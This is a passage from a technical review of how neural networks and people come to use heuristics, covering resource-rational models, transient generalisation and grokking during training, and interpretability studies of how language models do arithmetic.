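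| Known in advance | Network with the penalty | Network without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of the cues | Nearly all weight on one cue | Leans towards one cue at first, often combines several later |
| Direction of the cues | Nearly equal weights | Nearly equal at first, less equal later |
| Neither | Varied weights on several cues | Varied weights on several cues |

If high values are always good and there has been no feedback yet, nothing distinguishes the four cues, so even the Bayesian estimate gives them equal weight. Later feedback shows which cues matter more in the current task. The unpenalised network uses that feedback, but the penalised network mostly keeps its starting weights, presumably because the machinery for tracking the evidence takes more bits than the improvement is worth.

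The same reasoning suggests why neither heuristic appeared in the last environment. With a known ranking, a network using a single-cue rule only has to learn whether high values of the top cue are good or bad. Without the ranking, it would first have to find the best cue by tracking all four, so the rule would barely reduce what it has to learn. The heuristics reduce how much the network must learn from feedback, but not the final arithmetic, since the fixed formula always multiplies all four cues by their weights.

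### Comparisons with human choices

Binz and colleagues then gave similar tasks to students, who judged which of two aliens would win a sports competition. Each student did 30 tasks of ten choices each, with all the cues freely visible.

| Information given | Students | Average correct | Best description of individual choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 28 | 68% | Single-cue rule for 23 |
| Direction | 24 | 74% | Equal weighting for all 24 |
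| Neither, with only two cues | 27 | 72% | Penalised network for 22 |

(In the first two experiments, the researchers left the penalised network out of the individual comparisons because its predictions overlapped with those of the heuristic.)

The match is impressive because most earlier studies with free information had found that people combined cues, and the simulations predicted which rule would appear in each condition. But the comparison favored the heuristics more than it might seem, because the "ideal observer" among the rival models did not use the ranking or the directions. In the direction experiment, it had to learn from feedback that high values were good, which the students already knew. The last experiment also began with four cues, and Binz and colleagues reduced these to two after many students scored close to chance.

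The penalised network had some freedom that the simple heuristics lacked, because β was fitted to each student's choices. Response times were not used to fit β, so they provide a partial check. In all three experiments, students whose choices fitted a heavier penalty also tended to answer faster.

An earlier paper, *Where Do Heuristics Come From?* (Binz and Endres, 2019), used the same kind of penalty on a two-armed bandit task. The player chooses ten times between two options with unknown average payoffs, and must decide when to try the less familiar one. Networks with a heavy penalty mostly followed the estimated payoffs. Those with a lighter penalty behaved more like the unpenalised network, which also took account of uncertainty. The paper compared the networks with existing data from 44 people. For 42 of them, the family of penalised networks fitted much better than a rule based on estimated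 payoffs alone. Across the whole group, the family also fitted better than two standard exploration strategies, but its penalty could vary from person to person, whereas each of those strategies was fixed.

In the bandit study, increasing β is mathematically equivalent to approximate Bayesian inference about the network's weights from a smaller assumed dataset. The same choices could therefore come from a learner with little storage or from one with little experience.

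### Opposite errors from one network

*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) addressed a puzzle about human judgement. In some studies, such as those of the cab problem, people give too little weight to the prior (base-rate neglect). In others, they give too little weight to new evidence (conservatism), which a habit of ignoring priors cannot explain.

Dasgupta and colleagues' model is a network that learns to go straight from a question about probabilities to an approximate posterior. Because its capacity is limited, training makes it more accurate on common questions than on rare ones. They showed that the network gives too little weight to the prior or to the evidence, depending on which questions it usually gets. In an experiment with people, they could control which error appeared by changing the mix of questions. According to *Meta-Learned Models of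 Cognition*, the network captured both errors with just one hidden unit.

As an extreme case, suppose a network can use only one of the two numbers in the cab problem. If it trains on cities where the two colours are about equally common but witnesses vary a lot in reliability, it should use the witness. In the original problem it would then answer 0.8, as people typically do. If it trains on cities with very different mixtures of cabs and nearly useless witnesses, it should use the mixture, and would answer 0.15. Each network uses the better of the two methods for its own training questions. Dasgupta's (2019) thesis, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, describes the general mechanism as reusing earlier computations, which saves effort but causes errors when a new question is unlike the old ones.

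### Heuristics as extreme priors

Heuristics can also come from Bayesian inference without any penalty on computation, as Bhui and colleagues noted. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) showed that Bayesian inference turns into a heuristic as a suitable prior becomes infinitely strong.

A simplified version of the idea uses two cues. Suppose fitting the data alone gives weights of 0.6 and 0.2, while the prior is that both are close to 0.4. If prior and data count equally, the estimates are 0.5 and 0.3. If the prior counts nine times as much, they are 0.42 and 0.38. In the limit, both are 0.4 regardless of the data, and the predictor is tallying, or weighting the cues equally. Take-the-best was harder to derive, and Binz and colleagues report that Parpart, Jones and Love had to add a separate decision rule to obtain it.

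The limit is optimal only if the cues really are equal, or as unequal as take-the-best requires. Otherwise, a Bayesian predictor with the right, weaker prior has a lower expected loss. The connection therefore supports using heuristics as approximations to Bayesian inference but doesn't show that they beat it.

### When ignoring information reduces error

Some evidence seems to show that heuristics can outperform more complex methods. In a 1999 comparison on 20 real-world problems, take-the-best predicted about as well as logistic regression, a standard method that estimates a weight for every cue. When later researchers scored only predictions on new data, take-the-best did better than all its competitors. Psychologists call this a less-is-more effect, and it is strongest when data are scarce.

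The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton explained it in 2009 with a standard result from statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging a method's predictions over all the datasets it might have received. Variance measures how much those predictions change from one dataset to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

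Suppose an outcome equals 0.6 times one cue plus 0.4 times another, plus noise. The cues are unrelated, and each cue and the noise have a variance of 1. Estimating both weights from n observations is unbiased, but each estimate has a variance of about 1/n, which adds about 2/n to the error. Fixing both weights at 0.5 removes this variance but makes each weight wrong by 0.1, which adds 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 to the error for any n. The last column below is for a Bayesian predictor whose prior puts each weight at about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

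| Observations | Estimated weights | Equal weights | Bayesian predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.020 | 0.0018 |

(Errors above the unavoidable noise.)

With 20 observations, ignoring the data and using equal weights reduces the excess error by 80%, even though those weights are wrong. With 1,000, it makes the excess error ten times larger. The Bayesian predictor does better than both throughout because its prior suits the problem and it relies on the data only as far as they are informative. A badly chosen prior could make it worse than either. The less-is-more effect is therefore evidence against estimating every weight from scratch, but not against Bayesian inference with a good prior.

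For a language model, the advantage that heuristics get from lower variance depends on how much data a task has. Pretraining supplies so many examples of common patterns that the advantage should be small for them. It matters more for rare tasks and for tasks the model has to learn from a few examples in a prompt. It also makes the effect of a description-length penalty harder to interpret. *Specialization in Hierarchical Learning Systems* (Hihn and Braun, 2020) treats a KL penalty on a model's parameters as regularisation, a constraint that reduces overfitting. A penalised network might therefore learn a heuristic because the heuristic generalises better, regardless of how much information it takes to store. That is less likely to explain the results of Binz and colleagues, who could generate new training tasks as needed.

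### Fixed computation per token

Developers of language models do not usually include this kind of description-length penalty. But a transformer is also limited by its fixed number of layers, because it performs the same number of successive steps per token whether the text so far leaves two plausible hypotheses or two thousand.

Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this limit in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*. They built families of about 12,000 hidden Markov models from shared parts so they could compute the Bayes-optimal forecast exactly. Each training sequence came from one member of a family. At the start of a sequence, many members are still plausible, and an exact forecast has to average over them. If each token ruled out half the remaining candidates, 375 would be left after five tokens and one after about 14.

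Transformers of four sizes all matched the Bayesian forecasts at the very beginning of a sequence. The gap between their forecasts and the Bayesian ones rose sharply within the first few tokens, then shrank as evidence accumulated. Gagnon and colleagues suggest that the networks memorise average token frequencies for very short contexts, which soon fails because the number of possible openings grows exponentially with their length. With 50 symbols, there are 50 openings of one token and 125,000 of three.

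Larger networks had a smaller gap early in the sequence, but the rise never disappeared. Training on more short sequences did not help much either. This fits Feder and Urbanke's finding that the gap for their hidden-pairing source was larger early in a sequence. Neither result shows which method the networks use while the evidence is ambiguous. It could be a recognisable heuristic or an inaccurate version of the Bayesian calculation.

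If the cause is a shortage of computation, more computation should help. Gagnon and colleagues tested this by splitting the work between two networks. One proposed several hypotheses that fitted the tokens so far, and the other, a transformer, made a forecast for each hypothesis. The system then averaged the forecasts. With a transformer of 1.1 million weights, the forecasts improved with every increase in the number of proposals. With five proposals, they were about as good as those of an ordinary transformer with 6.3 million weights.

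The comparison makes the method look better than it is because it leaves out the weights of the second network, which the researchers deliberately made larger than necessary. For the largest transformer, the split system did worse than the transformer alone, however many proposals it used. So the results support the idea that small networks lack computation, but they are not good evidence that large ones need this remedy. Models that write out their reasoning can get more computation another way, since each extra token brings another pass through the layers.

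### Can any behaviour be called optimal?

Explanations based on limited resources can be too flexible. In the earlier example of cue lookups, the size of the penalty determined which rule was rational, so whichever rule an agent uses, some penalty makes it optimal. If a researcher chooses the penalty after seeing the behaviour, the explanation will always fit, so the fit doesn't explain why the agent uses that rule.

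In 2003, the psychologist Ben Newell and his colleagues made a similar complaint about the idea that people have a toolbox of heuristics. They argued that the theory is nearly unfalsifiable unless it predicts which heuristic people will use in which environment. Binz and colleagues answer that their model does make such predictions. The simulations kept β at 0.01 and changed only the information about the cues. The prediction would have failed if the students who knew the cues' directions had relied on a single cue.

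Researchers can test a penalty per lookup in the same way, by estimating it from some cases and using it to predict others. Full weighting takes two more lookups than take-the-best, so it is worthwhile when its gain in accuracy is more than twice the penalty. Suppose an agent uses take-the-best when the gain is 0.05 and full weighting when it is 0.10. Its penalty must then be between 0.025 and 0.05, so it should use full weighting when the gain is 0.20 and take-the-best when it is 0.03. If it used take-the-best in both new cases, that would refute the hypothesis of a constant penalty, because using take-the-best at a gain of 0.20 requires a penalty above 0.10.

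*Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* (2025) describes an attempt to infer people's processing limits from their behaviour. Recurrent networks without constraints learned the optimal strategy for a task, which differed substantially from what people did. The researchers then added the inferred limits, including a processing bottleneck and a limited working memory. The network with all of these limits matched people's responses best. Because each limit affected the strategy separately, the limits were harder to adjust freely than a single overall penalty.

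Calling a heuristic the best a limited network can learn also requires specifying the environment. In 2020, Szollosi and Newell objected that rational models often depend on the researcher's own representation of the environment. Binz and colleagues accept that their artificial tasks may not resemble the decisions people face, and suggest training on a collection of real decisions.

AI systems are easier to study in this respect. Developers know the number of layers and weights, any length penalty, and the training data, so for a simple task they can calculate the best method within those limits before training. They would find it much harder to measure how many bits a method would take up in a given network, or how strongly the optimiser is biased towards it. Without some independent measure of these quantities, calling a language model's shortcut resource-rational is open to the same objection.

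## How does the preferred strategy change during training?

A network can switch strategies during training even if its size, task and loss function stay the same. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains such switches by a trade-off between prediction loss and complexity that shifts as training continues. The paper also estimates each strategy's complexity without using the network's behaviour, which partly answers the objection that any behaviour can look optimal under some penalty.

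### Memorising and generalising predictors

In their simplest task, an urn holds balls of several types in fixed proportions. Before training, the researchers create D urns by drawing the proportions at random, with every mixture equally likely. D is called the task diversity. Each training sequence is a series of draws from one of these urns, with the ball put back each time. A transformer has to predict each ball from the earlier ones. The sequences are always new, so the transformer gains nothing by memorising them, but it can memorise the urns.

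The memorising predictor is Bayes-optimal for a prior over the D urns used in training, while the generalising predictor is Bayes-optimal for a prior over the whole distribution the urns came from. In the urn task, the generalising predictor is the earlier rule, which adds one to each count and rescales.

Suppose there are only two training urns, A and B, and the first three balls are red, red and blue. These draws have a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.098 from urn A and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002 from urn B, so the posterior probability of A is 0.98.

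| Next ball | Urn A | Urn B | Memorising forecast | Generalising forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.688 | 0.500 |
| Blue | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.333 |
| Green | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.112 | 0.167 |

The memorising predictor has almost identified the urn after three draws, while the generalising predictor still has to estimate its proportions. But on a new urn of mostly blue balls, the memorising predictor never gives blue a probability above 0.2, whereas the generalising predictor gives it 0.91 after 20 blue balls in a row.

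For any finite number of urns, the memorising predictor has the lowest expected loss on the training distribution, so by the log-loss argument it is the target of training. With a moderate number of tasks, however, transformers first resemble the generalising predictor and do well on unfamiliar tasks, then lose this ability as training continues. Researchers call this transient generalisation. An explanation has to cover both why a network learns the less accurate rule at all and why it later drops it.

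### The loss-complexity trade-off

Wurgaft and colleagues model training as Bayesian inference about which of the two predictors to use. After N training steps on D tasks, the log of the posterior odds in favour of memorising is

η = γ × N^(1 − α) × ΔL − C, where C = ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

- ΔL is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. It shrinks as D grows, because a large enough collection of urns resembles the full distribution.
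- N^(1 − α) measures how much evidence the network has absorbed. For an ideal Bayesian learner, evidence would grow in proportion to N. A real network's loss tends to fall as a power of N, with exponent α, so each step teaches it less than the one before. Adding up these shrinking contributions gives N^(1 − α).
- γ is a scaling constant that absorbs details such as the batch size and the network's initial loss.
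- K_M and K_G are the lengths in bits of the shortest programs for the memorising and generalising predictors. K_M grows with D because the memorising program has to include a table of urns.
- β controls how strongly length counts against a predictor, whose prior probability is proportional to 2^(−K^β). (It is an exponent here, unlike the penalty weight β in the work of Binz and colleagues.)

The model's forecast is a weighted average of the two predictors' forecasts. The memorising predictor's forecast has weight 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), so the two weights are equal when η is zero.

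As an invented illustration, let α be 0.5, γ be 1 and ΔL be 0.01. The loss term is then 0.01 × √N.

| Training steps | Loss term | Weight on memorising if C = 5 | Weight on memorising if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 2 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| 250,000 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| 490,000 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Doubling the complexity term moves the switch from 250,000 to 1,000,000 steps. More tasks would also reduce ΔL, and if ΔL fell to 0.005, the switch would come at 4,000,000 steps.

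This would explain both puzzles. Early in training there is little evidence, so the simpler predictor is preferred despite its higher loss. The evidence grows while the complexity term stays fixed, so the more accurate predictor eventually replaces it. The trade-off resembles the objective that Binz and colleagues used, prediction loss plus description length, except that here nobody adds a complexity penalty to the loss.

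### How well the formula fits

The researchers tested the formula on the urn task and two others. In linear regression, the network predicts the next output of an unknown linear function from example inputs and outputs. The generalising predictor here is ridge regression, which fits the examples in the prompt while pulling its estimates towards zero. In classification, the network labels a noisy item, either by recalling a label stored in its weights or by copying the label of a similar item in the prompt.

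The formula was compared with transformers on 72 maps. Each map held the task, context length, problem dimension and network width fixed, and covered many points in training across 11 runs with different task diversities. The values of α, β and γ were fitted to 80% of the conditions, and the rest were kept for checking. Comparing the formula's predictions with the transformers' gave an average R² of 0.97 in regression, a rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn task and an agreement score of 0.92 in classification. An earlier method fitted a separate weight for every condition, which would require more than 900 weights for many of these maps.

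Three parameters is few for a whole map, but the held-out conditions came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so testing on them mostly measures interpolation. A harder test is the prediction that adding tasks delays the switch to memorising more than proportionally. Wurgaft and colleagues trained on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million. The delay grew faster than the number of urns, but the last two switches came later than predicted.

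Those runs also used a learning rate that fell during training. With a constant rate, networks often stopped partway to the memorising predictor, which is inconsistent with the formula when memorising has the lower loss. A falling rate helped networks reach that predictor, but not reliably. In one regression experiment, it worked with 500 warm-up steps but failed with 5,000.

Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. On this account, the penalty on complexity is weaker in larger networks, which makes sense if a table of tasks takes up a smaller share of a larger network. But the researchers fitted β separately at each width, so the formula describes the effect of width without predicting it.

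The complexity estimates are the weakest part of the account. The shortest program for a predictor cannot be computed, so the researchers wrote each predictor in Python, compressed the code and any stored tables with four standard file compressors, and used the smallest result. A short Python program could still be hard for a transformer to implement. In three classification conditions, networks memorised small numbers of items where the formula predicted they would generalise, and the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising program by five to improve the fit. After-the-fact adjustments like this make resource-based explanations too flexible, although this one affected only three of the 72 maps.

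The simplicity bias was also taken from earlier work rather than tested. Removing β made the penalty on complexity much too harsh, so the good fit depends on the penalty's shape as well as its presence. Researchers also have to supply the candidate strategies. In these toy tasks, two are enough after an early phase in which the network does something cruder, such as always predicting the average. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model.

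### Is the generalising solution Bayesian?

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that task diversity determines which predictor a network resembles. They trained transformers on regression problems with eight unknown weights and up to 16 examples. More training data per task moved the network towards the memorising predictor below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and towards ridge regression above it.

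They called the generalising solution non-Bayesian because it is not the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training tasks. The network did slightly worse than that predictor on the training tasks and much better on new ones. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether the solution counts as Bayesian depends on the prior. The generalising solution, ridge regression, is Bayes-optimal for the full distribution of tasks, and a learner whose prior favours simple predictors can be right to choose it even when memorising has the lower training loss.

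The disagreement is largely about words, since both groups agree on which predictors the networks resemble. One rule can therefore be both optimal inference and a heuristic. Ridge regression, for example, ignores useful information about which tasks occur in training, as a heuristic would, but it is optimal inference for someone who expects new tasks.

The two groups also disagree about whether generalisation above the threshold is permanent. Raventós and colleagues argued that further training only brings the network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that their networks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, but faster towards the memorising one, so they expect the networks to memorise eventually. The two observations are compatible, since a network can approach both predictors at once, but neither shows what would happen in a much longer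 run.

### Complexity, capacity or underfitting?

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, derive a similar trade-off from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. To leading order, the log odds in favour of memorising after n samples are

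n × (loss gap) − log n × (complexity gap).

In Carroll and colleagues' formula, the complexity penalty grows during training, but more slowly than the evidence. If the loss gap is 0.001 and the complexity gap is 10, the preferred strategy switches at about 117,000 samples. Doubling the complexity gap delays the switch to about 248,000 samples, a little more than twice as late. The same change made the switch four times as late in the earlier illustration of Wurgaft and colleagues' formula. Carroll and colleagues use their formula only for qualitative predictions, because it describes Bayesian inference over weights, not gradient descent.

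A trained network's complexity can be estimated from how much its loss rises when its weights move slightly. By this measure, the complexity of networks that memorised increased with the number of tasks, and overtook that of ridge regression at about the task diversity where transient generalisation began. This is more direct evidence for simplicity bias than a good fit using complexity estimates from compressed Python files. However, the estimate stopped rising above 32 tasks, possibly because the networks had not fully memorised the tasks.

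In experiments by Carroll and colleagues, networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended near the memorising predictor, and those trained on 362 or more stayed near ridge regression. In theory, all the networks should eventually move from ridge regression to memorising, and Carroll and colleagues leave open why some did not. Their threshold between these outcomes is also far lower than the one found by Raventós and colleagues, who used networks with eight layers instead of two. The studies differed in other ways too, but Raventós and colleagues found within their own experiments that larger networks had higher thresholds and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered them. The threshold therefore depends on the network and how it is trained, as well as on the data.

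Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) suggest in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that capacity can make generalisation permanent. They trained two-layer transformers on sets of Markov chains. A network could memorise the chains or generalise, and could use the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs. Networks almost always began by counting single tokens, a simple strategy that works on any chain but ignores token order. Those trained on few chains then memorised them, while those trained on more switched abruptly to counting pairs.

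Gibson and colleagues attribute this lower threshold to a race between the parts of the network that implement each strategy. They also found evidence of an upper threshold. The time a network spent counting pairs before it memorised grew roughly as one over the squared distance to that threshold, so halving the distance quadrupled the time. At the threshold, the time would be infinite, and they hypothesise that the network can no longer encode and retrieve the chains. By contrast, Wurgaft and colleagues' formula gives a finite time for any finite number of tasks, as long as memorising has a lower loss.

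In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) explain the change without a competition between strategies. They studied kernel regression, whose features are fixed, so it cannot build new internal mechanisms. As it received more data, it learned the average training task, then something close to ridge regression, and finally the individual tasks. They showed that the generalising solution is approximately the memorising solution without its more complicated polynomial terms. On this view, a network generalises temporarily because it has not finished learning to memorise, which is a form of underfitting.

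They then tested the idea on transformers by removing higher-order statistical features that distinguished the tasks from a bell-curve distribution, while keeping the number of training tasks fixed. This substantially delayed memorisation. The delay is hard to explain with a complexity measure based on the size of a task table, because the table has as many entries as before. The result still supports a simplicity bias, but towards low-degree functions rather than short programs.

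### Grokking

Earlier work on small transformers had found the opposite sequence. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that networks trained on modular arithmetic first memorised their training examples and then, after much more training, began to answer new questions correctly. They called this grokking. Addition modulo 113, for example, gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network sees the same questions repeatedly, and memorising here means storing their answers. The general solution is an internal algorithm for modular addition.

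*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay before a network generalises to competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms that produce answers. One memorises the training answers, and the other applies a general method. A circuit is efficient if it can give the right answer a high score using small weights, and the general circuit is the more efficient of the two. Even a network that already answers every training question correctly can lower its loss by becoming more confident. Because weight decay penalises large weights, the network incurs a smaller penalty when it gains this confidence through the general circuit. Training therefore strengthens the general circuit and weakens the memorising one.

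The account requires the general circuit to be both more efficient than the memorising circuit and slower to learn. In a simple simulation, test loss never fell when the general circuit had no efficiency advantage. When the two circuits learned equally fast, test loss fell without the delay.

Efficiency also depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for each extra example, while a general one does not, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if it continued training on a small enough subset of its data. Accuracy on new questions collapsed as predicted, at about the same dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. They also looked for partial grokking near the critical size, and at least 6 of 200 runs ended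 with middling accuracy. The collapse is stronger evidence for the theory, because the theory did not strictly require partial grokking.

The explanation depends on weight decay, but networks can grok without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar, weaker effect. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested different strengths of weight decay. None of the 20 runs with very weak decay grokked, while all 40 runs at intermediate strengths did. Within the intermediate range, stronger decay cut the average time to grok to about a sixth. With still stronger decay, only 3 of 20 runs grokked. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which delayed generalisation can occur without weight decay.

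A model that has learned to generalise can also lose that ability later in training. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports this after about 10 million training steps on the original dataset without weight decay. The circuit efficiency theory did not predict this collapse, which falls outside its assumptions.

Separate evidence gives some support to the role of learning speed. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured how long small transformers took to memorise and to generalise on modular arithmetic. Models began to grok consistently near the size at which the two times were equal. The main comparison covers only ten versions of the task, and its link with model size is a correlation.

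### Why the direction can reverse

The two sequences differ in what memorising achieves and in how quickly the network learns each strategy.

| | Urns, moderate diversity | Modular addition with weight decay and enough data |
|---|---|---|
| What the network memorises | Proportions in the training urns | Answers to the training questions |
| Lower prediction loss in training | Memorising | Little difference |
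| Simpler or more efficient | Generalising | Generalising |
| Learned first | Generalising | Memorising |
| Favoured later | Memorising | Generalising |

In the urn task, the memorising predictor continues to have lower loss, so with enough training the model can come to use it despite its complexity. In modular addition, both circuits can answer every training question, so which one training selects depends on their efficiency.

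Wurgaft and colleagues' formula captures the end of grokking but not the beginning. If ΔL is zero and C is 5, the weight on memorising is 0.007 at every step, so the network should never memorise. The formula has no term for how long gradient descent takes to build each mechanism. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the leading terms of their trade-off similarly do not account for a move to a simpler solution.

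Weight decay favours generalisation in both settings. In regression, it lowers the diversity threshold. Varma and colleagues note that Singh and colleagues found in-context learning faded without weight decay but stayed strong with it. Developers can therefore influence which strategy survives and how soon it appears.

Varma and colleagues expect changes in language models to be less abrupt than in grokking. Grokking needs a gap between a group of inefficient circuits that are learned quickly and a group of efficient circuits that are learned slowly. Predicting text draws on many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, and these probably vary widely in learning speed and efficiency.

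## Do trained networks compute general algorithms, search, or apply many small rules?

Most of the evidence so far has come from studying outputs, for example by measuring how closely a network's forecasts match those of a memorising or a generalising predictor. When two methods give the same outputs, researchers have to look inside the network to tell which one it uses. They record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input, then change some of them to see how the output changes. Much of this work uses addition, planetary motion and games, because people know explicit methods for these tasks and can check whether a network uses one of them.

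### Arithmetic with a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four pretrained language models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Their main results are for Llama3-8B, which reads each whole number up to 1,000 as one token. It therefore has to produce the answer, 158, in a single pass through its layers rather than digit by digit.

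Their main tool was activation patching, which works as follows.

1. Run the model on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and save its activations.
2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but replace the activation of one component with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the probability of 158 falls and the probability of 38 rises.

A component with a large effect carries information that the answer depends on. The researchers repeated the test for each attention head and feed-forward layer to find the model's arithmetic circuit. In this circuit, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then turn them into an answer there.

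To check that the circuit included every important component, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations of all components outside it with their averages over all arithmetic prompts. They measured performance as the correct answer's score divided by the highest score of any token. Faithfulness rescales this so that 0 is the performance with every component averaged and 1 is the full model's performance. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96, ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction.

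Within the feed-forward layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high. The researchers plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of input numbers and saw simple patterns in many of the plots. One neuron was highly active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, when the answer contained a certain digit, or when the two numbers were equal. In an automated test, 91% of the top neurons matched at least one such rule, meaning that the rule covered at least 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron most.

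Rules this crude can still identify an exact answer when combined. Suppose one rule raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of answers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of answers with 5 in the tens place. Of the 31 numbers from 150 to 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and only 158 fits all three rules. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a bag of heuristics because the rules act separately and each adds a little to the right answer's score.

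The researchers tested this idea by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts that the heuristic covered, and by less on other prompts. Some accuracy should remain if several rules support each answer. In a second test, the researchers used only the numbers in a prompt and its correct answer to predict which heuristics mattered. Removing the neurons for those heuristics lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. This is the best evidence for their account, because the prediction did not depend on how the neurons behaved on that prompt.

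The account explained errors less well. The prompts the model got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than those it got right, so a shortage of applicable rules does not seem to explain the errors. On the prompts it got wrong, the neurons contributed slightly less to the correct answer's score.

Nikankin and colleagues also looked for these heuristics in saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, from 23,000 training steps to the final 143,000. The heuristics built up gradually, and at each stage those that lasted to the end already supplied, on average, 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every version, so there was no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method or that the model switched methods late in training, as happens in grokking. But Pythia may not show how a better model learns to add, because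 even after training it answered only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions correctly on numbers up to 300.

### Rival accounts of addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion after studying how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. Nikankin and colleagues had also studied the first two models. In all three, nine quantities closely described the activation for a number *a*: *a* itself, and the sine and cosine of 2π*a*/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each sine and cosine pair places the number on a circle that repeats every T units, and combining a circle with the linear term *a* gives a helix.

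On this representation, a network can add two numbers by adding their angles. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm, and first proposed it for small networks trained on modular addition, the task used to study grokking. For 36 + 59, two of the dials work like this:

| Dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every 10 (36° per unit) | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | Ends in 5 |
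| Repeats every 100 (3.6° per unit) | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The second dial also encodes the last digit, but it separates neighbouring answers by only 3.6°, so a small error would change the result. The first dial is less sensitive to error because it separates last digits by 36°. Both dials have the same position for 95 and 195, and the straight-line component helps distinguish them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a prompt with the wrong first number, then replacing that number's activation with the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. Deleting the helix from the activation hurt performance about as much as deleting the whole activation. They then traced the calculation through GPT-J and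 found that attention heads carry the two helices to the last position, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, but they suspect it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a third mechanism in 2025. The method in *Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's feed-forward layers with a more interpretable substitute and traces which of the substitute's features, or recognisable patterns of activity, contribute to an output. Researchers applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One combines "near 36" with "near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit exactly, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. The answer near 92 that ends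 in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as schools teach. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports a similar split, in which feed-forward layers mainly approximate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly compute properties such as whether it is even.

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because both could describe the same neurons in GPT-J. A neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 8 looks like a small rule when plotted alone, but it would look the same if it were responding to the component that repeats every ten units. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 could likewise be responding to the linear component.

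The remaining disagreement is about how the parts are organised. In a bag of heuristics, each rule responds to its own pattern in the inputs, while in the Clock algorithm the later layers all use one shared representation of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching results are good evidence of a shared representation for two-digit addition. The evidence is weaker for other tasks. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than a general-purpose statistical summary of the activations with the same number of components. Kantamneni and Tegmark also accept that the Clock could be one of several methods working together, especially in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less effect. Nikankin and colleagues, who favour the bag-of-heuristics account, similarly argue that periodic features are only part of a larger mechanism.

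### Longer inputs and reused parts

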